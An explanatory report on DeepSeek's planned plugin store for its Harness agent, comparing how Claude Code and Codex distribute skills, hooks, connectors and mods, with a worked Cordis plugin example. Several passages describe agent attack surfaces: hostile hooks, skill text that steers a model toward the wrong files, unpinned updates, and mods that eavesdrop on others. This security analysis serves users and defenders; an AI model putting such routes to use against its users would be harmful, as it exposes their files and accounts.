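# DeepSeek's planned official plugin marketplace for Harness

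## Agents, plugins and stores: the background

DeepSeek Harness is an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a computer. Anyone can extend it with add-on packages called plugins. On 5 November 2026 its maker, DeepSeek, said it would build an official store where authors could upload plugins and users could find them (杨, *DeepSeek Harness*, 2026). At the time, users found plugins through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, or through lists that other people kept.

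DeepSeek is a Chinese company based in Hangzhou that develops large language models, a kind of AI that takes in text and produces more text. It publishes models for anyone to download and also sells access to them over the internet. DeepSeek also makes Harness, which Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* (2026) likens to the operating system that a language model needs before it can work as an agent.

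The plan affects safety because plugins are code written by other people, and an agent acts on its user's machine. A harmful plugin may be able to reach the same files and accounts as the agent. Users' safety therefore depends a good deal on who reviews plugins before people install them, if anyone does.

### What a harness adds to a model

A language model on its own can only answer with text, so it can describe how to repair a program but cannot open the file. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, a command line or a browser. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, permissions and working loop. DeepSeek calls the model the soul of an agent, and the harness the part that lets the agent understand its surroundings, use tools and keep working. The word "harness" covers any software of this kind, including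 Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, while "Harness" with a capital H is DeepSeek's product.

A small repair job shows the division of labour. In its documentation Anthropic follows an agent through the request to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts, which in a typical project would hold the log-in code. (A test here is a short program that checks whether other code does what it should.) Before anything happens, the harness puts together a prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt contains the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of every tool on offer. Then the loop starts:

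1. The model replies with a request to run the project's tests. The harness checks that it may run this command, runs it, and sends back the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file of tests that goes with it. The harness sends back the contents of both.
3. The model asks for a change to auth.ts and then for another run of the tests. The harness makes the change and runs them, and all three pass.
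4. The model writes a sentence to say that it has fixed the bug. Since it asks for no further tool, the loop ends and the user has control again.

The model only produces text, so it never touches the folder directly. Some of that text is a request in a fixed format that the harness recognises. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes the same cycle in Codex, where each query to the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool. The harness carries out any request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again.

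The harness checks permissions after the model requests an action and before the action runs. In Claude Code, a user can approve some tools in advance, block others, and write narrower rules, such as one that allows any command beginning with "npm". Suppose the user has approved file reading and npm commands. The first test run and the two file reads then go ahead without a pause. No rule covers the change to auth.ts, so the harness falls back on its general setting, which may be to stop and ask. If the user refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot go on. A user can also turn off the prompts entirely, which Anthropic advises doing only in isolated environments.

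Accounts differ slightly on what determines when the work is over. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* says the harness does, and that it also runs commands and manages permissions. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions, the loop ends when the model makes no more tool calls, though the harness can end it earlier. For example, a limit of two passes would have stopped the job above before the model changed anything.

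Harness does the same kind of work. A sample on DeepSeek's product page shows a repair to a function that returned a name exactly as typed. The repaired function strips stray spaces and returns "Untitled" if nothing is left.

### Tokens, APIs and daily users

"Token" is one of three terms that come up whenever DeepSeek reports on Harness. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, and companies use it to measure usage and bill for it. DeepSeek's usage guide, *Token 用量计算*, gives a rule of thumb of about 0.3 tokens per English character and 0.6 per Chinese character. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives the length of the US Declaration of Independence as 1,695 tokens.

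Agents use far more tokens than that. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness typically sends the whole history each time. Once the agent has read auth.ts, the contents of that file go back to the model with every later request. Providers reuse earlier computation on unchanged text and often charge less for that text. In September 2026 DeepSeek offered some new desktop users a credit of 6 yuan, less than one US dollar. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *DeepSeek Harness装上桌面*, reported an estimate that in typical agent work the credit would buy about 120 million tokens of repeated input, 1.48 million of fresh input and 520,000 of output. By that estimate, about 98 percent of the tokens are text the model has already processed. A very large token count for an agent product is therefore weak evidence of how much new work people are doing with it.

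An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules by which one program makes requests of another. Harness uses DeepSeek's API to send prompts to the company's servers and get replies. A "plugin API", by contrast, is the set of functions and rules through which a plugin interacts with Harness itself.

Daily active users are the people who used a product on a given day. DeepSeek's number for Harness covers only those who reach a model through its own official API, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026), so it excludes people who run Harness with another company's model.

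### What the different extensions would add

"Extension" is the general term for anything third parties add to an agent. The main kinds do quite different things, and the log-in bug illustrates the differences.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. A team might write down its debugging routine, which could be to reproduce the failure first, then check recent changes and add a test that will catch the bug if it returns. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code*, the model initially receives only a short description of each skill, and the full text loads when the skill is used. The model interprets the instructions, so the outcome can vary from one run to the next.

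A connector gives the agent access to outside tools or data, usually through MCP (the Model Context Protocol), an open standard for such links. One connector could let the agent open the customer's original complaint in the team's bug tracker, and another could let it query the database to see which accounts fail to log in. Each connector adds tools to the list the model can choose from, but the harness's protections do not always cover them. Codex, for example, describes a sandbox (a set of limits on which files and networks a command may use) to its model, but Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Tools connected through MCP have to enforce their own limits.

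A hook is a command or function that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work, without the model having to call it. For example, a hook could run a style checker after every change to auth.ts, or block any change to the file where the project keeps its passwords. Anthropic recommends hooks for rules that must hold every time, because the model may not follow a written instruction. Hostile hooks are worrying for the same reason, since an attacker does not have to trick the model into running them.

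The meaning of "plugin" depends on the product. In Claude Code, a plugin is a bundle that can include skills, hooks, connectors and subagents (helper agents that work separately and report back), all installed together. The team could use one to add the debugging routine, the link to the bug tracker and the guard on the password file to its next project.

DeepSeek built Harness on a plugin framework, Cordis, and made every capability a plugin, including the models, tools, sandboxes, storage, user interface and the loop itself. A Harness plugin could add a debugging routine too, but it could also replace the model that reads auth.ts or the sandbox in which the tests run. That makes it harder to judge from outside than a page of instructions, though a page of instructions can also mislead a model. Plugin counts from the two products therefore do not measure the same thing.

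### Four jobs of a store

People use the word "store" for at least four jobs:

- Hosting is keeping a plugin's files on a server and sending them to whoever installs it.
- Listing is telling users that the plugin exists, with a description, a search box and usually some kind of ranking.
- Reviewing is checking what the plugin does, before or after it becomes available, and removing it if it turns out to be harmful.
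- Paying or promoting authors covers money, credits and publicity, anything that gives people a reason to write plugins and keep them working.

For most iPhone apps, Apple stores the files, runs the search page, reviews apps before release, handles payments and chooses some apps to feature. Because this arrangement is so familiar, people can easily mistake these separate jobs for a single job.

npm, the public registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code, works differently. It hosts the files and offers a search page, but anyone with an account can publish, and nobody at npm has to approve a package first. Much of the checking falls to outside security companies and to the programmers who use the packages. Authors who want to earn something from their work generally look elsewhere, to sponsors or to an employer.

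Developers can already distribute Harness plugins through npm, without an official DeepSeek store. Since the desktop version came out on 29 September 2026, users have been able to install a plugin by typing its npm package name into the plugin page, 智东西 reported.

Plugins were listed in more scattered places. DeepSeek's site sends visitors to a GitHub topic, a label that authors attach to their own projects. Users could also switch on an experimental feature. According to 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026), it let them add third-party indexes, which are plugin lists from someone other than DeepSeek, in a tab named "Discover" and install plugins from there.

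There is less evidence of plugin review. HOL Registry's *DeepSeek Harness AI plugins*, an outside directory, advertises security scans and a trust ranking. Its page showed zero plugins, which could mean that the catalogue was empty or that the page had not finished loading. Either way, it is poor evidence that anyone was checking Harness plugins on a large scale.

Cui Tianyi, who leads the Harness team, had informally promoted individual plugins by October, including a file-management sidebar and a tool for monitoring how much text is in the model's context window. A formal promotion scheme, with token credits and publicity for plugin authors, was still at the expressions-of-interest stage in early November, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026).

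When different bodies index, host and review plugins, protection for users can have gaps. An index can list a package that nobody has reviewed, and a user who sees it near the top may well assume that somebody has. A host can delete a harmful package while copies stay on the machines of everyone who installed it. Reviewing is also difficult because software changes. Checking a plugin's first version reveals little about the second, which the author may release a week later to people who already trust the plugin.

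## October 2025 to autumn 2026: how Claude Code and Codex came to distribute extensions

By the time DeepSeek announced its store, Anthropic had spent about a year working out who should host, list and review extensions for Claude Code. Anthropic lets anyone host and list plugins, and checks the ones in its own directory. OpenAI's Codex started with instruction files and MCP connections and added skills later. Skills and MCP servers can now be moved between the two products fairly easily, but most other kinds of extension cannot.

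### The first plugins

Before October 2025, Claude Code users could write their own commands, hooks and subagents, but they had no simple way to share a whole set. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins* says the company added plugins because users wanted to share their increasingly powerful setups with teammates and the wider community.

Anthropic released plugins that month as a public beta, in the terminal and in the code editor Visual Studio Code, according to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic launches unified plugin support for Claude Code in public beta* (2025). A plugin could bundle slash commands (shortcuts for frequently used prompts), subagents, hooks and MCP servers (the programs that supply a connector's tools). In the forum thread *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, BrutalCoding quoted the release notes for version 2.0.12, which already had commands for installing plugins,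 turning them on and off, managing marketplaces and checking a plugin's structure. A project could also name extra marketplaces in its settings, so that a whole team used the same catalogue.

Anthropic introduced skills later in October 2025, so they were not on the launch list. It now recommends them over custom commands, although old command files still work. Anthropic also extended the plugin format beyond programmers by bringing it to Cowork, an agent for office work. *Customize Cowork with plugins* introduced the change and suggested using plugins for sales, legal work and financial analysis.

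### What a plugin contains now

A Claude Code plugin is a folder, usually with a small file called a manifest that gives its name. Anthropic illustrates the layout with a plugin called my-plugin:

```
my-plugin/
├── .claude-plugin/plugin.json   the manifest
├── skills/review/SKILL.md       a skill, run as /my-plugin:review
├── agents/reviewer.md           a subagent
├── hooks/hooks.json             hooks
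└── .mcp.json                    an MCP server
```

The prefix in "/my-plugin:review" distinguishes skills when two authors choose the name "review". But Anthropic explains that every hook registered for an event runs when that event occurs, whichever plugin it came from. Someone who installs a plugin for its review skill may therefore also get a script that runs after every edit.

An enabled plugin affects a session even when nobody uses it. Claude Code sends the names and descriptions of the plugin's skills and subagents to the model on every turn, which uses tokens and space in the context window. Any MCP servers in the plugin run alongside the session with the user's own privileges. Claude Code has a sandbox, but Anthropic describes it as isolation for the Bash tool, through which the model runs shell commands. The Codex sandbox has a similar limit.

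### Catalogues that anyone can host

In Claude Code, a plugin marketplace is a folder or code repository with a file at .claude-plugin/marketplace.json that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Anthropic calls it a catalogue, not a hosted store. The company also runs a website named Claude Marketplace, where people can browse plugins, connectors and partners' products, but they cannot add the site to Claude Code as a marketplace.

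Of the four jobs of a store, a marketplace does the listing and may also do the hosting. The plugin's files can be in the same repository as the catalogue. Anthropic also allows an entry to point to another git repository (git is the standard system for tracking versions of code), a zip file on the web or an npm package. An entry can also name a command that produces the plugin's files on the user's machine. Claude Code displays that command and waits for approval, though a script can approve it in advance.

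A catalogue's owner may have no control over the code it links to. If an entry points to someone else's repository, the repository's owner can change the files after the catalogue's owner has looked at them, unless the entry specifies an exact version.

Anthropic sorts marketplaces into three tiers: official, community and third-party. It reserves certain names for the first two, and Claude Code accepts those names only from repositories under Anthropic's GitHub account. This stops a stranger from passing off a marketplace as Anthropic's by calling it "claude-plugins-official". The third-party tier includes marketplaces published by a user's colleagues as well as those published by strangers.

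The tiers show who publishes a catalogue but do not limit what its plugins can do. Anthropic warns that a plugin from any tier can run code with the user's privileges.

### From adding a marketplace to updating a plugin

Claude Code adds the official marketplace by itself the first time someone starts an interactive session in the terminal, unless company policy blocks it. For any other marketplace, Anthropic sets out a longer route:

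1. The user types "/plugin marketplace add" and the address of the repository. Claude Code copies the repository with whatever git credentials are already on the machine, so a private catalogue works as long as the user has access to it.
2. The marketplace's plugins appear in a "Discover" tab. The user picks one, or types "/plugin install" with the plugin's name, an @ sign and the marketplace's name.
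3. A details pane opens before anything is installed. It can list the commands, subagents, skills, hooks and servers that the plugin would add.
4. The user chooses whether the plugin should work in all of their projects, for everyone in the current project, or only for themselves in the current project.
5. Claude Code installs the plugin along with any other plugins it depends on, and reports whether it is ready or needs a reload.

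The details pane is the user's main chance to see what a plugin contains before installing it. For a plugin in the official marketplace, the pane can show the date of the last update and an estimate of how many tokens the plugin will use. For one from a local or custom marketplace, where the user most needs details, it may show only a notice that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. A cautious user then has to open the repository and read the files.

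The project-wide option adds an entry to the team's shared settings file. This enables the plugin for everyone, but each colleague still has to install it. Claude Code also doesn't add marketplaces named in a project's settings until the user accepts a prompt to trust the folder. Without that prompt, opening a stranger's project could add the stranger's marketplace.

Since Claude Code version 2.1.292, a single shell command can add an unfamiliar marketplace and install a plugin from it without asking the user to confirm the marketplace. The equivalent command inside a Claude Code session shows the source and asks for confirmation first. Anthropic presumably wanted the shell command to work in setup scripts, where nobody is present to answer, but it also means that a command pasted from a web page can do both in one step. A company's restrictions on marketplaces still apply to the shell command.

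In Claude Code, automatic plugin updates are on by default for most official marketplaces and for marketplaces that users add through their account on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. They are off by default for the community marketplace and third-party ones. Automatic updates download after a session starts and take effect in the next session. On claude.ai itself, a new version of a plugin from the directory or a marketplace reaches the user's account once it has synced from its source, and the user doesn't have to accept it.

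By default, users of a third-party plugin stay on the version they installed until they choose to update. This makes sense if the main worry is an author who turns hostile or loses control of an account, but it also means users keep any security hole in that version. No single command updates every plugin at once, and many people will probably never update theirs.

Removing a marketplace uninstalls every plugin the user installed from it, which is useful if the catalogue becomes untrustworthy and the user finds out.

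### What Anthropic reviews

An author who wants to reach people beyond their team or followers can submit a plugin to Anthropic's directory. Anthropic runs automated validation and a security scan on every version, and a person reviews each new listing before it goes live. Once the plugin passes, people on the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans can find and add it. These checks don't cover plugins that a user uploads or adds from a marketplace address, and Anthropic advises getting those only from trusted sources.

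The human check seems to apply only to the first listing, so the automated scan alone would have to catch harmful changes in later versions. A scanner can catch familiar warning signs in code, such as a script that sends a password file to an unknown server. It may have more trouble with a skill, where a few sentences of ordinary English can steer the model towards the wrong files.

In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic said that plugins in the community marketplace also had to pass automated validation and safety screening, and that the catalogue tied each one to a specific commit, an identifier for the exact state of its files at one moment. If the author later changed the repository, users would keep getting the version in the catalogue until somebody updated the entry. This stops an author from simply replacing the screened files with different ones. It does much less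 about a plugin that downloads more code while running, since the catalogue fixes only the plugin's own files.

Users have to add the community marketplace by hand, whereas the official one is there from the start. Most newcomers will therefore see the official marketplace first, so which marketplace lists a plugin probably has a large effect on how many people find it.

### How companies narrow the choice

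Companies can set stricter rules than Anthropic's through managed settings, which users' own settings cannot override. Administrators can permit only certain marketplaces or block particular ones, install chosen plugins on everyone's machine, and stop people from loading a plugin for one session straight from a folder. Without that last control, an employee could bypass the list of permitted marketplaces by downloading a plugin and loading it from its folder.

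A company can also keep its own marketplace in a private repository and require it on every machine. The marketplace can list the company's own plugins alongside outside plugins that someone at the company has read, each pinned to the version they read. The company takes over the reviewing, while much of the hosting stays where it was.

The controls on claude.ai are similar. On Team and Enterprise plans, Owners decide which sources members see and whether members can add their own. Members can turn off a plugin that is installed by default, but not one that is required. The organisation can also see how many members used a plugin in the last 30 days, which helps it find plugins that are no longer needed.

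Someone working alone gets few of these protections unless they set them up. By default, they have the trust prompt, the details pane and Anthropic's review of its directory, and otherwise rely on their own reading.

### Mods: plugins that run inside Claude Code

On 1 October 2026 Anthropic released mods, which let plugin authors change much more of Claude Code's behaviour. A mod is a plugin that also contains a JavaScript or TypeScript file whose functions Claude Code calls in response to events in a session. Mods are distributed through the same marketplaces as other plugins.

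The developer Jeroen Vonk (2026) compares mods with the older hooks in *Claude Code now has mods, and my own machine has no doorman*. He explains that an ordinary command hook starts a new script at each event, gives it a description of the event, and reads back a number that signals success or failure. The script retains no data from earlier runs. A mod loads once and stays loaded for the session, so it can keep counts or compare an action with an earlier one.

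Suppose that, while fixing the log-in bug, the model requests a command that would delete a folder. A mod can let the command run and then read the result, replace the command with a safer one, or block the request so that nothing later in the chain handles it.

A mod can also rewrite the user's prompt before the model reads it, answer a permission request for the user, and remove passwords from a tool's output before the model sees them. It can add buttons and panels to the screen. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 ‘모드’, 훅이 못 하던 프롬프트·화면까지 개발자가 고친다…샌드박스는 없다*, noted that hooks could not change prompts or the screen. Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with mods in TypeScript* adds that mods can replace built-in features.

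Anthropic has built some of Claude Code's features this way, including the /diff command and the part that sends usage data to the company. This makes Claude Code's design somewhat closer to that of Harness, which has a compatibility layer for mods.

Anthropic first presented the feature publicly on 3 September 2026, in a GitHub proposal called "Function Hooks" that asked whether users wanted it. Vonk searched copies of Claude Code on his own machine and found the underlying code in the build of 29 August, five days before the proposal. He points out that commenters were shaping the final form of something that already existed, but he does not accuse the company of anything, since building a prototype first is normal.

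#### What a mod can reach

Mods have the same access to the machine as Claude Code, and Anthropic does not sandbox them. Its guide also says each mod runs in its own sandbox, and Vonk explains how both statements can be true. The mod's file has no direct access to Node, the software that normally lets JavaScript programs open files and use the network, but Claude Code gives it functions for reading files, starting programs and going online. The isolation may keep the code tidy, but it does little to protect users from a malicious author.

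Mods form a chain in the order they load. The first one sees each event before the others and the result after them. A company can use that position to record every call that other mods make, but a malicious mod could use it to eavesdrop on them.

Anthropic's protective mod, sec-default, takes the first place only on Team and Enterprise plans or on machines with managed settings, so individual Pro and Max subscribers who haven't set up managed settings don't get it. It enforces only rules the organisation has already made, and it does not stop a mod from reading files or using the network.

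An update could also add a mod to a plugin that has only ever contained instructions. Vonk found no mods in the eleven plugins on his machine, which came from nine marketplaces. He checked only one machine, a week after the release, so his result is very weak evidence of how quickly authors are adopting mods. Others can easily repeat the check by searching each plugin's hooks.json file for the word "modules". Vonk had not yet run a mod when he wrote, and based his account on the announcement, the guide and the source code.

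#### When Claude writes the mod

Users can also ask the model to write a mod for them. Anthropic's *Create a mod* gives the example of a mod that shows which git branch, or line of development, the user is working on. In the stricter permission modes, Claude Code asks the user to approve each of the mod's files. When the first file is saved, Claude Code asks whether to run the session's mods and reload them as they change.

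Answering "Not now" postpones the mod rather than rejecting it. Its files stay in place, and it loads the next time that session starts unless the user deletes its folder. A mod that Claude writes does not load in a session where nobody is present to approve it, or in a folder the user has not trusted.

Companies also have separate controls for mods. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*, administrators can block those that users install, allow only the organisation's own, or write one that enforces company policy.

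### Codex and the formats it shares with Claude Code

Codex took instructions from a plain text file, AGENTS.md, before it had skills or plugins. A team writes down how to build the project, which tests to run and what to leave alone, and Codex puts the text into the prompt. According to Bolin's January 2026 account of the Codex loop, Codex looks for these files in the user's settings folder, and then in each folder from the top of the project down to the one where the user is working. By default it stops adding project instructions at 32 KiB, or roughly thirty thousand characters of English.

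Skill descriptions and MCP tools enter the Codex prompt in much the same way as in Claude Code.

Bolin also explains that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, and the list of tools comes near the beginning. If an MCP server changes its tools during a conversation and Codex passes the change on, the model has to process the whole history again. Similarly, if a user installs a plugin during a Claude Code session and loading it would invalidate the cached prompt, Claude Code warns the user and leaves the plugin pending.

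The products overlap because they share a few formats that one company published and the other adopted. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in 2025. OpenAI also based apps in ChatGPT, announced in October 2025, on MCP, so a company that builds an MCP server for its service can reuse much of that work in Codex, ChatGPT and Claude.

Anthropic released its skills format as an open standard, Agent Skills, in December 2025, and OpenAI added skills to Codex the same month. OpenAI appears to have added plugins in spring 2026 to package skills together with connections to outside services.

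AGENTS.md spread in the other direction, from Codex to Claude Code. For a long time, Claude Code read only its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md, so teams that used both products needed two files or a workaround. Since version 2.1.277, Claude Code can read AGENTS.md directly when a project has no CLAUDE.md.

A skill is the easiest extension to share because it contains so little. Its SKILL.md file opens with a short block of settings, including a description, and the rest is instructions for the model. Anthropic has added features beyond the standard, such as control over who can start a skill and the option to run it in a subagent. A skill that depends on these features may behave differently in other tools. It may also behave differently if it calls a script or program that the other user does not have.

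Even among Anthropic's own products, each one loads only the parts of a plugin that it supports:

| Part of a plugin | Chat | Cowork | Claude Code | Open standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agent Skills |
| Connector that works over the internet | Yes | Yes | Yes | MCP |
| Connector that runs on the user's computer | No | In sessions on the user's computer | Yes | MCP |
| Subagent | No | Yes | Yes | None |
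| Hook | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Mod | No | No | Yes | None |

In general, the parts with the most power over the program are the hardest to move to another harness. A skill consists of instructions that any capable model can read, but a mod calls functions that only Claude Code provides, so another harness has to imitate those functions before it can run the mod.

### One skill in both systems

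The debugging routine for the log-in bug makes a convenient test, since it consists of a few lines of text. In both products the team starts with a folder called fix-bug that contains one SKILL.md file:

```
---
name: fix-bug
description: Steps for fixing a reported bug in this team's code
---
1. Reproduce the failure before changing anything.
2. Read the recent changes to the files involved.
3. Fix the cause, then add a test that fails without the fix.
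```

To publish it for Claude Code, the team goes through these steps:

1. It creates a plugin folder, bug-routine, and puts the skill in bug-routine/skills/fix-bug. A manifest at bug-routine/.claude-plugin/plugin.json gives the plugin's name.
2. It starts Claude Code with the --plugin-dir option and the path to the folder. This loads the plugin for one session without a marketplace, and the team can try it by typing "/bug-routine:fix-bug".
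3. It creates a second folder, team-tools, for the marketplace, and copies the plugin into team-tools/plugins.
4. It writes the catalogue file at team-tools/.claude-plugin/marketplace.json:

```
{
  "name": "team-tools",
  "owner": { "name": "Login team" },
  "plugins": [
    {
      "name": "bug-routine",
      "source": "./plugins/bug-routine"
    }
  ]
}
```

5. It runs "claude plugin validate" on the marketplace folder, then adds the marketplace and installs the plugin on one of its own machines.
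6. It pushes the marketplace folder to GitHub or another git host. Colleagues add the marketplace from there and install "bug-routine@team-tools".

The fifth step has two parts because validation misses some mistakes. It catches broken syntax and missing fields, but a path to a nonexistent folder passes validation and fails only at installation. The plugin's name must also match in the manifest and the catalogue, or some commands will not find the plugin. Validation does not check whether the instructions are good or safe.

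None of this requires Anthropic's approval. The team needs to submit the plugin only if it wants it listed in the directory, and the automated scan and human review apply to that submission.

The team can copy the fix-bug folder unchanged to where Codex looks for skills, and can share the skill by keeping it in the project's repository. The Agent Skills standard does not cover Claude Code's manifest and catalogue, so the team has to follow OpenAI's packaging rules to distribute the skill as a Codex plugin.

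A larger extension would take more work. If the team's plugin also connected to its bug tracker, the MCP server could stay the same, but the team would have to rewrite the settings that start it, because Claude Code reads them from .mcp.json and Codex from config.toml. A hook that protects the password file would need testing in each product, because a hook that silently fails to run leaves the file unprotected.

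The team would then have two copies to maintain. Suppose it finds that the second instruction sends the model through months of irrelevant changes, and it corrects the plugin. Colleagues on Claude Code get the correction when they update the plugin, or without doing anything if they have turned on automatic updates for the team's marketplace. The folder copied into Codex has no link to the marketplace, so it keeps the old instruction until someone replaces it.

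## August 2026: DeepSeek releases Harness, in which every part is a plugin

DeepSeek built its agent, Harness, out of plugins from the start, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each built a working agent first and added support for other people's extensions later. DeepSeek released the first version, v0.1, on 13 August 2026 as a developer preview, with the source code on GitHub. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code if they keep the copyright notice.

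DeepSeek had formed the Harness team only that spring, under Cui Tianyi. Harness is built on Cordis, an older framework that the chatbot program Koishi already used. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (Shi, Zhang and Cui, 2026) sets out the theory behind Cordis.

i-SCOOP reported that the project passed 33,000 stars on GitHub within hours. Three days later the Italian IT firm noze (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness: plugins, core and capability seams*, counted 124,089. A star is little more than a bookmark, so these numbers show curiosity and say nothing about use.

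The software was at an early stage. The project's README has a warning in capital letters that later versions will break compatibility. On 16 August, noze found that the newest package on npm, 0.1.0-rc.6, did not match any commit in the public history, so outsiders could not check it against its exact source. By 21 August the repository had a tagged version, 0.1.1-rc.2, which the Chinese cloud company Qiniu used for a tutorial on writing plugins.

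### The anatomy of a plugin

A Harness plugin is a JavaScript or TypeScript module that exports a function named apply. When the plugin loads, Cordis calls this function with an object named ctx, short for "context". The plugin uses ctx to access the rest of the program, and Cordis uses it to record what the plugin has changed.

Plugins work together through services and events. A service is a capability that one plugin provides under a fixed name and other plugins can call. For example, ctx.tools holds the list of tools the model may use, and ctx.llm connects Harness to models.

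An event is a signal that something has happened or is about to happen. Before Harness edits auth.ts to fix the log-in bug, it emits an event named tools/pre-execute, and a plugin that guards the password file can inspect the request and stop it. Several plugins may listen to this event in a chain, and Qiniu warns that each must pass the request along correctly by calling the function next().

*Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* (2026) compares the code with that of Codex. It describes a Codex plugin as a folder of files that Codex reads, with any program in it running as a separate process. A Harness plugin runs inside the Harness process, keeps its own data in memory, and can call other plugins directly. This gives plugin authors more power, but if a user removes a plugin while others are calling it, they are left with references to something that no longer exists. Much of Cordis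 is designed to prevent this.

### A plugin that counts words

Language models are unreliable at counting, so a word counter is a reasonable first tool. This version adapts Qiniu's example, which counts characters and lines. The author downloads the Harness source, creates a folder in it named scratch-plugin, and saves the following as src/index.ts inside that folder:

```
import { defineTool } from '@deepseek-ai/dsh-tools'
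import type { Context } from '@deepseek-ai/cordis'

const countWords = defineTool({
  name: 'count_words',
  description: 'Count the words in a text.',
  parameters: {
    text: { type: 'string', description: 'The text to count.', required: true },
  },
  async execute(args) {
    const words = args.text.split(/\s+/u).filter(Boolean)
    return String(words.length)
  },
  output: {
    schema: { type: 'string' },
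    render: (_args, count) => [{ type: 'text', text: count }],
  },
})

export const name = 'word-count'
export const inject = ['tools']

export function apply(ctx: Context) {
  ctx.tools.register(countWords)
}
```

The line that begins "export const inject" declares the plugin's one dependency, the tools service. Cordis does not run apply until that service is available, so the author doesn't have to manage the order in which plugins load. The apply function then registers a tool named count_words. The model uses the tool's description to determine whether to call it.

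The tool requires a piece of text, as specified under "parameters". Harness checks the input against this requirement before it calls execute, which splits the text at spaces and line breaks and returns the number of pieces. The result must match the type under "output", and the render function converts it to a form the model can read.

Harness still has to learn that the plugin exists. The author writes a short configuration file, scratch-plugin/cordis.yml, with the real path to the code:

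```
- insert:
    - id: word-count
      name: '/path/to/deepseek-harness/scratch-plugin/src/index.ts'
```

The last step is to start Harness from the source folder with that file:

```
pnpm dsh web --patch ./scratch-plugin/cordis.yml
```

If the user asks how many words are in "Everything is a plugin", the model requests count_words with that text, and Harness runs the function and returns "4". The model might instead guess without using the tool, so Qiniu's test prompt requires the call. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the function counts a whole Chinese sentence as one word, a flaw that would matter to many of DeepSeek's users.

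To share the plugin, the author would wrap it in a bundle, an npm package that contains the code and the configuration rows that load it.

### Removing a plugin cleanly

The word counter contains no uninstall code. It registered its tool through ctx, so Cordis knows about the registration and cancels it when the plugin unloads. Other changes need some help from the author. If the plugin also saved a running total every five seconds, the author would start the timer inside ctx.effect and return a function that stops it:

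```
ctx.effect(() => {
  const timer = setInterval(saveTotal, 5000)
  return () => clearInterval(timer)
})
```

Shi and colleagues call the ability to remove a component and reverse its changes "temporal composability", or composability in time. They model each change as a function of this type:

```
e : Γ → Γ × (Γ → Γ)
```

Here Γ is the set of possible states of the shared context. Given the current state γ, the function e returns a new state δ and an undo function g, and the author must make sure that g(δ) = γ. The undo function only has to work on δ.

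When a plugin makes several changes, Cordis combines the undo functions in reverse order. For a word counter with a timer, the steps look like this:

```
γ0   tools: read, edit
γ1   tools: read, edit, count_words            undo g1: remove count_words
γ2   tools: read, edit, count_words; timer on  undo g2: stop the timer

unload:  g1(g2(γ2)) = g1(γ1) = γ0
```

This is simple when nothing else happens in between. But suppose a translation plugin adds its own tool after the word counter has loaded. Removing the word counter should leave the translation tool in place. It does if g1 deletes only the count_words entry, but if g1 restores a saved copy of the old list, the translation tool is removed too. Shi and colleagues therefore require that changes by different plugins be independent, which roughly means that their order doesn't affect the result.

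Cordis does not check either requirement. If a plugin's undo function is faulty, or a shared service's operations interfere with one another, some effects are left behind. Cleanup functions that take time also run concurrently, so Qiniu advises plugin authors to put cleanup steps that depend on each other into one function and wait for each to finish before starting the next.

Some actions cannot be undone. Shi and colleagues distinguish between acquiring a channel and sending something through it. Cordis can close a network connection that a plugin opened, but it cannot recall data sent through it. If a plugin has sent auth.ts to a stranger's server, removing the plugin does not delete the stranger's copy.

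### Dependencies that come and go

"Spatial composability", or composability in space, is the ability of components to declare what they need from each other, find it, and respond when it changes. The word counter needs the tools service. If a user replaces the plugin that provides this service, Cordis proceeds in a fixed order:

1. It marks the old provider as unloading, so that other plugins no longer count it as available.
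2. The word counter loses its dependency and runs its own cleanup. The old service still works during this step, because the cleanup may need it.
3. Once every dependent plugin has stopped, Cordis cleans up the old provider.
4. When the new provider is active, Cordis starts the word counter again.

Cordis identifies a service by the plugin instance that provides it, so dependent plugins do not reload if a provider changes its service without withdrawing it first. They may keep using what they read from the old version.

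Two plugins that each need the other will never start. Cordis could report such a cycle from the declarations alone, before running any code. Shi and colleagues recommend splitting the plugins up. For example, a web server may need an access controller to check requests, while the access controller needs the server so that administrators can change its rules. They split these into a basic server, a basic access controller, and two small plugins that each link the two for one purpose. This creates more plugins, and if every plugin in a group interacts with all the others, the number of links can grow with the square of the group's size.

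### What the paper proves, and what it measures

Suppose a user adds the word counter, switches to another model adapter, switches back, and removes a theme. Shi and colleagues' main result is a proof that the program ends up in the same state as if it had started with the final configuration, apart from differences that no plugin can observe. They also prove that the program eventually stops loading and unloading plugins.

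The theorem holds only if each plugin provides every service it declares. It excludes plugins that fail while loading, because the same plugin may fail under one order of events and succeed under another. It covers the state of the program but not the messages that plugins have sent. The theorem is about a mathematical model of Cordis, so a bug in the TypeScript code could still break the guarantee.

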